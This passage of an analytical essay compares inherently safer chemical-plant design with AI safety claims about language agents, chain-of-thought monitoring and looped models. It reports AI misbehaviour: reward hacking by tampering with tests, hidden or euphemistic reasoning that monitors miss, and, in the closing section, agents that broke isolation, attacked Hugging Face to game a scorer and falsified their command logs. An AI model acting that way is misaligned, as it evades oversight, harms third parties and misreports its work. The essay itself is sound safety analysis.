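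A year later Bayer announced a $25 million programme to cut its maximum stock by 80%, to 40,000 pounds, and remove the above-ground tank. It could do so largely because it was closing the pesticide units that the tank supplied. The remaining 40,000 pounds was still roughly half of what escaped at Bhopal, so the neighbours needed to know that quantity as well as the percentage reduction.

In February 2011 local residents went to court to stop Bayer from restarting MIC production. An independent expert appointed by the court studied two possible releases, one from a 5 mm leak and one from sabotage, and concluded that the risk was very low. The court never decided whether it was low enough. On 18 March Bayer abandoned the restart because the delay from the lawsuit would make it miss the growing season. That decision ended MIC production at Institute, where decades of safety studies had led only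 to reductions in MIC.

### What the National Research Council found

Bayer told the National Research Council committee that inherent safety was integral to the company's safety management. In 2012 the committee reported that Bayer and the earlier owners had assessed many hazards and reduced some of them, but had never systematically and completely assessed inherently safer processes. Whether a review considered inherent safety depended on what its leader knew, so the company could easily forget the idea over time.

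The plant's owners had identified 29 ways to make MIC and examined four alternatives in detail, and none was best in every respect. One produced about 1.5 kg of solid waste for every kilogram of MIC, and another had run only at less than 5% of the scale needed at the Institute plant. The committee did not conclude that Bayer had overlooked an obviously better process.

The need for pure MIC was a further obstacle. Aldicarb, the insecticide made at Institute, is highly toxic to people as well as pests, so the manufacturer bound it to grains of gypsum to keep farmers from breathing its dust. Impurities in the MIC could spoil the coating and create more dust, and the existing process made the purest MIC. Protecting farmers was therefore a reason to keep that process, even though its large stock of MIC endangered people living near the plant.

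The committee also warned companies against neglecting the rest of their safety management after making one process inherently safer. A change that removes one hazard leaves the others in place and may require new procedures. The 1985 leak at Institute showed that other chemicals can escape from a plant while attention is on a single one. Companies still need alarms, training, maintenance and emergency plans for the remaining hazards.

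### New Jersey and the dispute over mandatory reviews

New Jersey passed its Toxic Catastrophe Prevention Act in 1986 in response to Bhopal, and began to require reviews of inherently safer technology after the terrorist attacks of 2001. The New Jersey Administrative Code's *Inherently safer technology review*, in force since 2008, requires plants to consider the usual four strategies, under longer names.

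Guidance from the New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection (2019) is much looser. It ranks inherently safer technology above other risk reduction measures, but adds that both "can include passive, active, and procedural layers of protection". A plant operator could therefore describe a gas alarm or a training course as inherently safer technology. The state's preference for such technology then has little effect, because the same alarm can qualify as either kind of measure. This broader definition comes from the guidance, as the 2008 rule still lists only the four strategies.

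According to PEER, an environmental group that represents public employees, the rule also does not require plant owners to adopt any safer option. They only have to carry out a review and justify rejecting an option as infeasible. PEER called this a major weakness, and reported that the chemical industry had praised the rules while unions representing plant workers had condemned them.

Chemical companies have generally opposed stronger mandates. They argue that a regulator who forces a change may only move the hazard, and the cases above show that this does happen. The National Research Council notes that regulators have tended to reach the same conclusion. Contra Costa County in California, which has had its own ordinance since 1998, handles the problem case by case, and a plant there can reject an inherently safer option by showing, on accepted engineering principles, that it would increase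 risk. This seems a fair reply to the companies, since they have to show that the hazard would move instead of just raising the possibility.

Opponents also object that nobody can measure inherent safety well enough to regulate it. The National Research Council agrees that there is no accepted measure. Many of the proposed indices combine fire, explosion and toxicity into one score, using weights that their designers have not clearly justified. Hendershot, who worked in the industry, points out that engineering methods cannot determine how much extra cancer risk is worth accepting for a lower risk of explosion. But reviewers do not need a single score. They can list how each option affects each hazard and show how the hazards were weighed, so that residents and workers can challenge the weighting.

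The objection about cost is harder to answer. A full study of one alternative process typically costs several million dollars, and New Jersey's early reviews found new measures at only 19% of facilities. One explanation is that the state's plants had already taken the practicable steps during their years under the 1986 Act. Contra Costa officials report that major accidents have declined steadily under their ordinance, but their figures exclude transport accidents, and smaller stocks might have shifted the hazard to transport. It is difficult to check the results independently in either place because public access to plant records is limited.

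The evidence supports requiring companies to review inherently safer designs better than it supports requiring them to adopt the safest one. Bayer believed it was already considering inherent safety, and a required review would have exposed the gap between that belief and its practice. A requirement to adopt the safest process would have been hard to apply at Institute, because no process there was safest for everyone.

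### Six types of failure

Claims about AI designs can fail in the same ways as these industrial ones:

1. **New hazard:** the design removes one hazard and introduces another, as CFCs did.
2. **Moved hazard:** other people or places take on the danger, as when FMC brought its pesticide production to Institute.
3. **Returning hazard:** a later change undoes the protection, as when carbaryl production switched to MIC.
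4. **Stretched label:** people describe ordinary safeguards as inherently safer, as New Jersey's guidance allows.
5. **Useful hazard:** the dangerous property is the one that people want, as with petrol.
6. **Neglected safeguards:** people relax their other precautions after one inherently safer change, which the National Research Council warned against.

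## Agents that store their goals and plans as text

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023) that language agents, whose goals and plans a person can read and edit, are much safer than agents whose goals exist only as numbers inside a neural network. The danger they address is losing control of artificial general intelligence, which they describe as an agent that can make and carry out complex long-term plans for a wide range of goals. They concluded that the rise of language agents should reduce the estimated chance that such a loss of control ends in existential catastrophe by roughly a factor of ten.

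### How a language agent works

Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues described in 2023. Each resident is a language agent that starts with a short written biography covering its job, relationships and goals. The agent then repeats a cycle:

1. The simulation describes the agent's surroundings in sentences, and the scaffold adds them to a file called the memory stream.
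2. The file soon becomes too long to use in full, so the scaffold asks a language model (GPT-3.5 Turbo in Smallville) to score the memories for importance and pick out the relevant ones.
3. The model draws more general conclusions from those memories, about the agent's friendships for example, and the scaffold stores these too.
4. The scaffold gives the model the selected memories and the agent's goals, and the model writes a plan for the day.
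5. The agent acts on the plan, and the model revises it if something unexpected happens.

One resident, Sam Moore, began a day with the goal of running in a local election and spent it asking for votes. By evening the whole town was discussing his chances. Sam's goal was a sentence in a file, so the experimenters could read it or replace it. The model did the reasoning, but its weights did not change, and the only information it had from earlier calls was what the scaffold put back into its prompt, the text it receives.

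### Three problems the design is meant to solve

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that this architecture reduces or removes three problems that affect agents trained by reinforcement learning.

Reward misspecification occurs when the score used in training fails to capture what the developer wants. In one experiment, researchers wanted an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, so they rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The agent learned to flip the red brick over. The developer of a language agent can instead write "Put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos" and rely on the model's common sense.

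In goal misgeneralisation, the agent is scored correctly but learns the wrong goal, because two things went together during training. Agents that learned to open chests with keys, in a setting with many chests and few keys, kept collecting keys for their own sake when keys were plentiful. Another agent, trained to find a yellow diagonal line, usually chose a yellow gem over a red diagonal line, because its training had not settled whether colour or shape mattered. A developer can tell a language agent which one matters, and its language model already has the information that spare keys are useless once every chest is open.

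The third problem is uninterpretability, which means that people cannot work out the reasons for a neural network's decision from its numbers. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that the model inside a language agent is just as hard to interpret as any other, and they compare it to a human brain. People cannot follow each other's neurons, but they explain each other's behaviour quite well by beliefs and desires, and a language agent stores its equivalents of these as text.

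The first two arguments are convincing about the agent's instructions, since current models interpret "stacking" correctly. But a model can do so without being disposed to follow the instruction. That disposition comes from the model's own training, which can have the same two problems. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini give examples themselves. Models trained on human approval tend to adjust their answers to the user's predicted views, and InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained to answer harmless questions helpfully, explained how to steal without getting caught. The architecture therefore moves part of the hazard from the agent's goal to the model that interprets it.

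### The calculation

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from four probabilities that the researcher Joseph Carlsmith published in 2021. Each assumes that AGI exists and that the earlier steps have happened, and none covers catastrophes that people cause deliberately. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that language agents lower the first and third probabilities "very substantially" and the second "moderately", and they try two readings of those words. In the first, they divide the first and third probabilities by ten and the second by two. In the other, they reduce the first and third by 50% and the second by 25%.

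| Step | Carlsmith | Larger reductions | Smaller reductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI that is unlikely to seek power is much harder to build than AGI that performs similarly but lacks this safety | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Some AGI systems meet inputs that cause them to seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| Their power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers humanity | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
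| All four | About 10% | About 0.05% | About 1.9% |

The first probability falls because developers can state goals and limits in words, such as "Do not harm humans". The second falls because an agent that is easier to align should seek power in response to fewer inputs. The third falls because a person, or a less capable AI system, could read the agent's files, find a plan to gain power, and shut the agent down.

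The two readings give a 200-fold reduction and a fivefold one, so the headline factor of ten is a judgement between them. The cut to the third probability is the least secure. It applies only if AGI has proved hard to make safe and some systems are already seeking power. In many such worlds, the written goals would already have failed to control the agent, which is a reason to distrust the written plans too. But an agent might seek power openly, and then the files would still help. If the third probability stays at 0.4, the 0.05% estimate rises to 0.5%.

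All three reductions also depend on the premise that the stored sentences govern what the agent does. If, for illustration, the risk is 0.05% when this premise is true and 10% when it is false, then a 10% chance that it is false puts the overall risk at about 1%, twenty times the lower figure, and a 50% chance puts it at about 5%. The same arithmetic applies to doubt about which architecture will prevail, because the reductions assume that language agents are likely to be widely used.

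### Whether the stored text controls the agent

A stored goal works as intended only if the scaffold passes it to the model intact and the model acts on the text's ordinary meaning.

The scaffold can break the link between the stored text and the agent's behavior. A programmer could add code that reverses the meaning of every task when storing it and again when retrieving it. The file would contain "Do not write a poem" while the agent wrote a poem, and anyone who read only the file would draw the wrong conclusion. A defender of language agents can reasonably reply that an engineer can read the scaffold's code, find the rule and translate the file. But an inspector then needs the code as well as the file, and anyone who edits the scaffold can change what the file means.

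The reply does not extend to the model, because nobody can read the rule it applies. The scaffold ensures that the model receives the sentence "Organize a Valentine's Day party", but not that the resulting plan is for a party. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider a future "GPT-10" that has developed goals of its own and writes party plans that secretly serve them. They think this is unlikely to succeed, because nobody tells the model that its answers drive an agent. It therefore has no incentive to mislead and no information about which answers would steer the agent. Its weights also do not change while the agent runs, so a long-term scheme would have to be stored in the memory file, where people could read it.

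These defences depend on how developers build the agent. A prompt that lists available tools, earlier attempts and their results makes it fairly obvious that the answer will drive an agent. If similar circumstances lead the model to the same conclusion each time, it can also work out a scheme again at every call and leave nothing suspicious in the file. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini knew of an experiment in which models' written reasoning left out the bias behind their answers, but they doubted that the result held for newer models.

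They also suggest having a model such as GPT-4 grade each plan for danger, or letting the agent act only when ten copies of its model recommend the same plan. The ten copies would share nearly all their weaknesses, so their agreement would add little protection against a goal that all ten had learned. A different model is a better check if it can detect danger in a plan written by a more capable one.

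Their most promising suggestion is to stop improving the model's reasoning and give the agent better memory and tools instead. If progress came from chaining together many small steps by a fixed model, each step would leave little room for hidden planning, and everything passed between steps would be text. A model trained only to imitate human writing is also less likely to exceed human ability than one trained to win. A chess program that learns to predict people's moves will play roughly as people do, whereas AlphaZero, which was trained to win, became far stronger than any human player. This argument holds only as long as nobody rewards the model for the long-term results of its plans.

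### Reinforcement learning on long tasks

In August 2023, developers typically built a language agent by putting a scaffold around a general-purpose model. In a paper published online that month, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini contrasted such agents with those trained by reinforcement learning and urged researchers to invest in language agents. They acknowledged that language agents might do worse at tasks that need know-how or trial and error, and suggested adding reinforcement learning for narrow skills.

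Developers now train the language model itself by reinforcement learning on long tasks that involve tools, so many of today's agents belong to both categories the paper contrasted.

Suppose a developer rewards a coding agent whenever its repaired program passes a set of tests. The user's request is still in English, but tampering with the tests may earn the reward too, which is reward misspecification again. If passing the tests and repairing the fault nearly always went together in training, the model may learn to pursue passing the tests instead of repairing the fault, which is goal misgeneralisation. Thousands of practice tasks also teach the model how its scaffold behaves, which gives it the information that a scheming model would need. Training also favours notes that help the agent finish the task, whether or not a person can follow them. If the developer penalises notes that mention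 cheating, the model may learn to cheat without mentioning it.

An agent trained this way won't necessarily go wrong. Developers can also reward it for following instructions, and people can still find many faults by reading its notes. But the training brings back a hazard, much as the switch to MIC did at Institute. This hazard is harder to notice than a new chemical process because the agent's files still contain ordinary sentences.

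One could answer that an agent trained by reinforcement learning is not the architecture the paper defended. That preserves the argument but limits it to fewer systems, whereas the calculation assumed that language agents would be common. Goldstein's later work is also less reassuring about alignment in general. In a reply to critics in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne restated several challenges to the idea that humanity will survive by aligning powerful AI, including the prospect that AI systems will form goals that conflict with human ones.

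### Safety-first architectures

Eric Drexler, a researcher at the University of Oxford, thought that agents based on language models were "opaque, unitary, and perhaps not the best point of departure" for safe AI. He proposed "open agencies", in which some models propose plans, others criticise and compare them, and others carry out limited tasks with budgets and deadlines. He was thinking of large projects such as building a factory or developing a drug, but the pattern also suits planning a trip, where the limited task is to make the reservations.

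The text matters more here than in a single agent's notes because one component devises the plan and another needs a description of it to carry it out. If the planning model omits part of a scheme, the next component may never carry out that part, unless it infers what is missing or the wording conveys it in a way the critics miss. Drexler adds that critics can reject a plan simply because its explanation is poor.

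However, the critics are still active safeguards, and the planning model still has whatever abilities make it dangerous. Drexler also points out that his design specifies roles, not which systems fill them, so one very capable model could fill them all. The critics would then miss the same problems the planner misses.

Several researchers have pursued designs of this kind. Brendon Wong describes two projects, his own and a more ambitious one by David Dalrymple. Wong's uses only components that people can build with existing technology, while Dalrymple's would use a detailed simulation of the world to specify goals and assess the outcomes of plans.

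Wen (2025), in *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference*, makes the boldest claim. Wen, of IBM, starts from active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent tries to keep its observations close to what its internal model predicts. The agent does this by minimising variational free energy, which is complexity (how far its beliefs have moved from its prior beliefs) minus accuracy (how well its current beliefs predict what it has observed). Researchers usually represent the agent's beliefs and preferences as tables of numbers. Wen would write them as sentences and arrange many agents in a hierarchy, with human values at the top and preferences passing down.

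A language model would then have to judge complexity and accuracy in words and revise its analysis until two versions of the formula led to the same conclusion, so the mathematics would constrain the agent only as far as the model's judgement was sound. Wen's "compositional safety guarantees" are also mostly active safeguards. Higher agents must approve anything that could spread a lower agent's error, and several agents check critical decisions. Some safety constraints that are supposed to be immutable are part of the prompts, so anyone who controls the scaffold can edit them. The system can also create new agents with different preferences when it gets stuck.

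Wen acknowledges that the work is conceptual, that its predictions are hypothetical, and that natural language may not make the system as transparent as hoped. It is too early to call the design "inherently safer".

### Deliberate misuse

In *Language Agents and Malevolent Design*, Yum (2024) accepts that language agents may be easier to align, but argues that this is why they are likely to do more harm than good. Terrorists, like developers, could give such an agent its goals in plain English. Criminal groups and hostile states have strong incentives to build harmful systems, and technical difficulty is part of what holds them back.

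In *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, Kirk-Giannini replied that Yum should have compared a world with language agents to one in which AI research continues without them. Yum instead weighed benefits such as cancer detection against harms such as surveillance, but most of these benefits and harms would arrive in either world. Yum's list of harms also left out a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, which language agents are supposed to make less likely.

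Kirk-Giannini is right about the baseline, and Yum does not show that the overall effect would be harmful. But both agree that there may be a trade-off. Making an agent easier for its user to control reduces the danger of losing control of it but increases the danger to anyone the user wants to harm.

### The seven questions applied

Language agents are easier to supervise than agents with no readable memory, which is a good reason to prefer them. However, little of that advantage is inherent to the architecture.

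1. The hazard is that an agent pursues a goal that its operators cannot discover or correct.
2. The alternative is an agent of similar ability whose goals exist only inside a network. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also accept that building no agents at all may be safer than either.
3. The separate memory is an inherent feature, since deleting the file removes what it recorded, though not what the model learned in training. The rest depends on inspection. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine a language agent that runs a mining submarine, out of contact with people, and disturbs an unknown intelligent species. They concede that it might dangerously carry on mining, but expect its reasoning to remain readable. With nobody there to read it, only an automatic monitor could intervene.
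4. Further reinforcement learning could bring the hazard back, as could a memory that stores numbers instead of sentences. Developers can make either change, and a customer who controls the scaffold may be able to make the second. An agent can also simply produce more text than anyone reads.
5. The design moves some of the hazard into the language model, and easier control creates opportunities for misuse.
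6. If nobody reads the files, a language agent can do as much damage as another agent with the same abilities and tools. The architecture puts no upper limit on the harm.
7. "We can read its plans" is weak evidence of safety by itself. The staff at Flixborough could see the bent pipe, too.

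## Whether a model's written reasoning reveals its computation

Before a language agent stores a plan, its model often works the plan out in a chain of thought. An inspector who reads that text might find an aim that the finished plan leaves out, but only if the text is accurate. Faithfulness is the degree to which the chain of thought reflects what produced the answer. Monitorability is how well an observer can detect relevant behaviour by reading it. A chain of thought can omit most of the computation and still be monitorable, as long as it contains the information the observer needs.

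### Why hard problems make a model write

Most language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. For each word it writes, the model sends numbers through the stack once, from first layer to last. This is called a forward pass. Each layer can build only on the results of earlier layers, so the number of layers limits how many dependent steps the model can complete in one pass.

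Suppose a model has 48 layers and each layer can do one step of a calculation. If a problem takes 200 steps, and each step needs the result of the one before, the model cannot solve it in a single pass. But if the model writes down its result after 40 steps, the next pass can read that result at the first layer and continue, so five passes complete the calculation. The text acts as working memory, like the paper a person uses for long division, and people can read it.

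This argument covers only problems that are too long for one pass. On an easier problem, the model may settle on an answer at once and then write a plausible justification for it. Even on a hard problem, the words may not mean what they appear to mean. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes cases in which a model needs the extra computation that comes with writing, but the words do not reflect that computation.

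The argument also depends on the architecture. Some designs need text for any reasoning beyond one pass, some research models reason entirely in internal numbers, and others fall in between. No developer has confirmed using a purely internal design in a leading model. Davies and Bearman expect commercial pressure toward such designs, because a model that didn't have to write out its reasoning might be cheaper and more capable.

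### Five conditions for useful monitoring

Davies and Bearman identify five conditions that make up the case for reading a model's reasoning, and propose something for developers to publish about each.

| Condition | Example of a failure | What developers should publish |
|---|---|---|
| The text exists, and the model needs it for complex reasoning | The model reasons in internal numbers instead | Access to the raw text for qualified outsiders, and details of the architecture |
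| People can read it | The wording drifts into a compressed style | A legibility score from 0 to 4 |
| It is faithful | The text justifies an answer the model had already settled on | Results from several kinds of faithfulness test |
| A monitor that reads it catches harmful behaviour | The monitor is too weak to recognise the danger | The share of harmful behaviour the monitor misses |
| It adds to what the actions alone reveal | The text is too poor to help | The monitor's performance with and without the text |

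Each condition matters only if the earlier ones hold. Architecture most directly affects the first, because it determines how much a model can do without writing. Training strongly influences whether the text is readable and faithful, and somebody has to build a competent monitor. A developer can therefore choose an architecture that needs text and still get text that is useless for monitoring.

If an agent deletes a company's files, the log of its commands is enough to show it. But if a model does badly on a test of dangerous abilities, the log cannot show whether it lacked the ability or underperformed on purpose, while its written reasoning might. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan et al., 2025) found that monitors that read the chain of thought did better in practical settings than monitors that saw only actions.

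Davies and Bearman also checked what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish. None of the three reported on all five conditions, though each condition appeared in at least one company's reports. Most of the results came from the developers' own private tests, so outsiders could not repeat them or compare models across companies.

### How researchers score monitorability

In a common test, researchers ask a model the same question with and without a hint, see whether the hint changed the answer, and then check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint. Researchers were running such tests by 2023, when Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubted that the early results would hold for newer models.

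Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, use a score that allows for answers the model would have got right anyway. For each question, let *a* be the share of runs with a correct answer when the hint is present, and *b* the share when it is absent. Let *f* be the share of correct runs with the hint in which a monitor finds that the reasoning relied on it. Then:

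- minimum share of correct answers due to the hint: *R* = (*a* − *b*) ÷ *a*
- monitorability score: *f* ÷ *R*, with a maximum of 1

Suppose a model answers correctly in 80 of 100 runs with the hint and in 20 of 100 without it. Then *R* is (0.8 − 0.2) ÷ 0.8, or 0.75, so the hint accounts for at least 60 of the 80 correct answers. If the monitor flags 45 of those 80, *f* is 0.5625 and the score is 0.5625 ÷ 0.75, or 0.75. The monitor flagged 45 runs when it should have flagged at least 60.

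The score doesn't penalize false alarms, so a monitor that flagged every run would get a perfect 1. It is also the same whether or not the 45 flagged runs are among the 60 that depended on the hint. Wang and colleagues ran each question only four times in each condition, so the score for a single question is very coarse, and only averages over many questions are informative. OpenAI's measure also counts how often a monitor correctly passes a run with nothing to flag, so the two sets of scores are not comparable.

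### What the experiments found

Guan and colleagues at OpenAI proposed three kinds of test. An intervention test changes the model's surroundings, for example by adding a hint, and checks whether a monitor can tell that the change influenced the answer. A process test uses problems with few possible routes to a solution, such as a proof that needs a particular theorem, and checks whether the monitor can identify the steps the model took. In an outcome-property test, the monitor predicts something about the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), reported that reading the reasoning could be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone, but researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere were already worried that the advantage might not last.

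Wang and colleagues ran intervention tests on eight sets of questions. In five sets, covering logic, health, safety, engineering and science, the hint was the correct answer, presented as the user's guess. In the other three, covering general knowledge, personal preferences and legal judgments, the hint was an extra condition the model was supposed to take into account. A separate language model served as the monitor.

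Six ordinary models that were not told to hide anything scored between 67% and 77% on average. The omissions that researchers saw in 2023 therefore persist in some models from 2025 and 2026, although these were fairly small models that anyone can download.

Scores depended heavily on the type of question. Models can sometimes withhold their reasons, so Wang and colleagues also ran versions of the test that told the model not to reveal the hint. In one of these, the six models still scored 94% to 100% on the legal questions, but only 28% to 49% on the science questions. This is probably because a legal argument has to mention the condition it depends on, whereas a model can write a scientific argument without mentioning the user's guess. A good score on one kind of task is therefore weak evidence of how a model would score on another.

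The largest models have similar problems. According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic consistently finds some unfaithful reasoning when it audits its own models, though less in the more powerful ones.

### GPT-6 Astra

In July 2025, about forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations published the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). They called monitorability a "new and fragile opportunity" and asked developers to measure it, publish the results and consider monitorability alongside capability when deciding whether to train or release a model (TNW, 2026).

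OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The accompanying safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), describes a "substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". Most of the decrease occurred because Astra wrote less reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and more often wrote almost none or none at all, which left the monitor with less evidence.

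When OpenAI compared chains of thought of equal length, the gap largely closed on several tests but remained on two. One of the two used health questions to test whether a patient's opinion influenced the model's answers. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, while Astra's reasoning gave what looked like an independent rationale. Yet its final answers acknowledged the influence more often than Sol's did. In a coding test, Sol tended to describe a forbidden workaround as bypassing the rule, while Astra often described it as ordinary code cleanup. OpenAI did not regard this as clear evidence of deliberate concealment, but a monitor can miss a euphemism whether or not it is deliberate.

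Astra also completed a far wider range of tasks than earlier models could when OpenAI prevented it from reasoning in text. Some of these tasks required an immediate numerical answer, so it could not work the problem out elsewhere in the output. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measured this ability with competition mathematics. It estimated that, without writing any reasoning, Astra solves half of the problems that take a human 30.9 minutes, while Sol solves half of those that take 3.6 minutes. The institute warned that Astra's figure might be too high if some of the problems had appeared in its training data.

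This weakens the working-memory argument. A model needs to write out its reasoning only when a problem is too long for one pass, and there are now fewer such problems. A monitor should still find evidence of a harmful plan that takes long reasoning, and OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning of that length inside unrelated text, but shorter plans may leave no written trace.

The institute also found that Astra followed instructions about the form of its own reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. OpenAI's version of this test includes harmless requests, such as writing only in lower-case letters. A chain of thought is weaker evidence if the model can shape it at will, though a model with this ability may never use it to mislead anyone.

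Astra's actions were easier to interpret than Sol's when a monitor saw only the actions. But when the monitor could see everything, including the reasoning, it generally did worse with Astra. OpenAI released Astra anyway, on the grounds that it was more likely than Sol to respect safety and security restrictions. In a simulation based on 54,218 internal OpenAI coding tasks, a monitor flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour 34 times and Sol 73 times.

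That comparison supports OpenAI's decision, but it depends on a monitor, and monitors generally catch less of what Astra does. Some of the difference between 34 and 73 could come from missed cases. The effect may be small, because serious misbehaviour in this simulation meant acts like deleting stored data without permission, which a monitor can often detect from the actions themselves.

Davies and Bearman note that Anthropic has raised similar concerns, particularly about its Mythos models. Google DeepMind described its Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than earlier models, but still found its reasoning "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation". The company's safety researchers had already written in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) that they were preparing for the loss of monitorability. They expected to rely next on AI control, a set of safeguards intended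 to work even if a model tries to get around them.

Users of ChatGPT would not have noticed any of this, because the change came with an ordinary product release. The permanence question is about who could bring a hazard back, and in this case the developer did so while building a more capable model.

### Looped models

Some press reports attributed Astra's unwritten reasoning to a looped design, in which a model passes its internal state through the same layers several times before writing each word. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed these reports. OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architectural changes do not explain why Astra controls the form of its reasoning better than earlier models. That statement does not cover Astra's greater ability to work without writing, although OpenAI found that the two changes were correlated.

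Wang and colleagues write the design as a formula. Let *M* stand for the whole stack of *L* layers and *T* for the number of loops. The model is then

*F* = output ∘ *M* ∘ *M* ∘ … ∘ *M* ∘ input, where *M* appears *T* times.

The symbol ∘ means that the operation on its right feeds its result into the one on its left. The input step turns words into numbers, and the output step turns the final numbers into a prediction of the next word. An ordinary model has *T* = 1. The effective depth is *L* × *T*, so looping allows more steps per word without adding layers. If only some layers repeat, the effective depth is the number of layers that run once plus *T* times the number that repeat.

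Ouro-2.6B, a small looped model from ByteDance, has 48 layers and normally runs through them four times, which gives it an effective depth of 192. If each layer does one step, as assumed earlier, the model could do 192 of the problem's 200 steps before writing anything. With eight loops, its effective depth would be 384, enough to finish the problem without writing anything down. This is a good theoretical reason to expect looping to make written reasoning less necessary.

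Wang and colleagues tested this on Ouro-2.6B and the smaller Ouro-1.4B, because they could change the number of loops while keeping everything else about the model the same. They used four, six and eight loops. When the prompt told the model not to mention the hint, the smaller model's scores fell on three of the eight sets of questions:

| Questions | Score with four loops | Score with eight loops |
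|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

Scores on the other five sets stayed fairly stable. In one logic puzzle, the model had to match five chapter titles to five students. It mentioned the user's guess in its reasoning 22 times with four loops, six times with six loops and never with eight, although it still ended with the assignment the user had suggested.

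Shorter reasoning caused much of Astra's decline, but it does not seem to have caused these declines. The models wrote about as much with eight loops as with four, and neither changes in length (Spearman's ρ = 0.248, *p* = 0.172) nor changes in accuracy (ρ = −0.126, *p* = 0.493) correlated significantly with changes in the score. With only 32 comparisons, though, these tests could easily miss a modest relationship. How well the result applies to looped models in normal use is also uncertain, because the declines appeared when the team went beyond four loops, Ouro's usual setting.

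The team then compared a different looped model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, with six ordinary models of similar size or depth. The results suggest that looping doesn't always reduce monitorability. When the prompt didn't tell the models to conceal the hint, Nanbeige averaged 81%, higher than all six. When the prompt told them not to mention the hint, it averaged 79%, while the others ranged from 66% to 79%.

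These models differ in their training data and abilities as well as their architecture, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of looping. Nanbeige also loops only twice. The two results are compatible if extra loops make some reasoning less visible but differences in training have a larger effect. We can infer little about Astra from either result, because it is far more capable than any of these models, whether or not it is looped. An inspector should want to know the number of loops, but that number alone does not reliably indicate how well a model can be monitored.

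### Training for monitorability

If training has a large effect on monitorability, developers may be able to train for it. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that ordinary training shapes the chain of thought to help produce a good answer. A monitor uses the same text for another purpose, and ordinary training does not ensure that the text contains what the monitor needs, though sometimes it does.

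The method rewards reasoning that makes the model's output more predictable. The model writes several chains of thought for the same prompt, each followed by an answer. The method then compares each answer's probability after its own chain with its average probability across all the chains. Suppose there are four chains, and one answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.2 after each of the other three. The average is 0.35, so the chain earns ln(0.8 ÷ 0.35), or about 0.83, before an adjustment for the answer's length. If the answer were equally probable after all four chains, the reward would be ln 1 = 0, because reading the chain would not help anyone predict the answer.

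A model could earn this reward by inventing a private code that links its reasoning to its answers. To discourage this, the training also penalises the model for changing which answers follow from a given chain of thought. The method does not use a monitor's verdicts, so it does not directly teach the model what a particular monitor looks for.

In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained a large open model, GPT-OSS-120B, to reason more briefly, as companies do to save money. Another model rated the reasoning from 0 to 4 for completeness and legibility, and the average rating on a set of hard science questions fell from 3.794 to 3.480. The new training then recovered 56.3% of that loss while keeping 80.2% of the reduction in length. On a set of mathematics problems that neither stage of training had used, it recovered only 23.6% of the loss.

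Another experiment used a smaller model that usually cheated on coding tasks and rarely mentioned it in its reasoning. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught 1.4% of the cheating before the model received the new training and 37.4% afterwards, with false alarms on 3.9% of honest solutions. The model's rate of cheating also fell from 86.3% to 26.6%, so the training changed its behaviour as well as its description of that behaviour.

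These are substantial improvements, but the monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheating. The ratings in the first experiment also measured whether the text contained enough reasoning to reach the answer, and an invented justification could meet that standard. The experiments don't show that the method would make a model as capable as Astra monitorable again.

Training GPT-OSS-120B for brevity reduced its monitorability without any change to the architecture, and companies have a financial reason to do the same. A developer who advertises readable reasoning as a safety feature would therefore need to measure monitorability again after every round of training.

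### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a set of difficult computer security tasks. It meant to isolate the agents from one another and the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents communicated on an improvised message board and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, and they seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

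The agents' reasoning was often very open. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes an agent that called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and then reasoned its way towards continuing. Another called what the others were doing "clearly unethical" and refused to join in. In places, the reasoning was also more reliable than the record of the agents' actions. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified some recorded commands in about 7% of the transcripts examined, though only on a small scale. The agents showed little interest in altering their reasoning.

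Nobody was reading the agents' written reasoning at the time. OpenAI monitored the reasoning of many models in training and most of its internal coding agents, but had not switched on these monitors for the ExploitGym evaluations. The agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, and a security alert led OpenAI to investigate on 19 July. OpenAI later concluded that its current monitoring system would have caught the early activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

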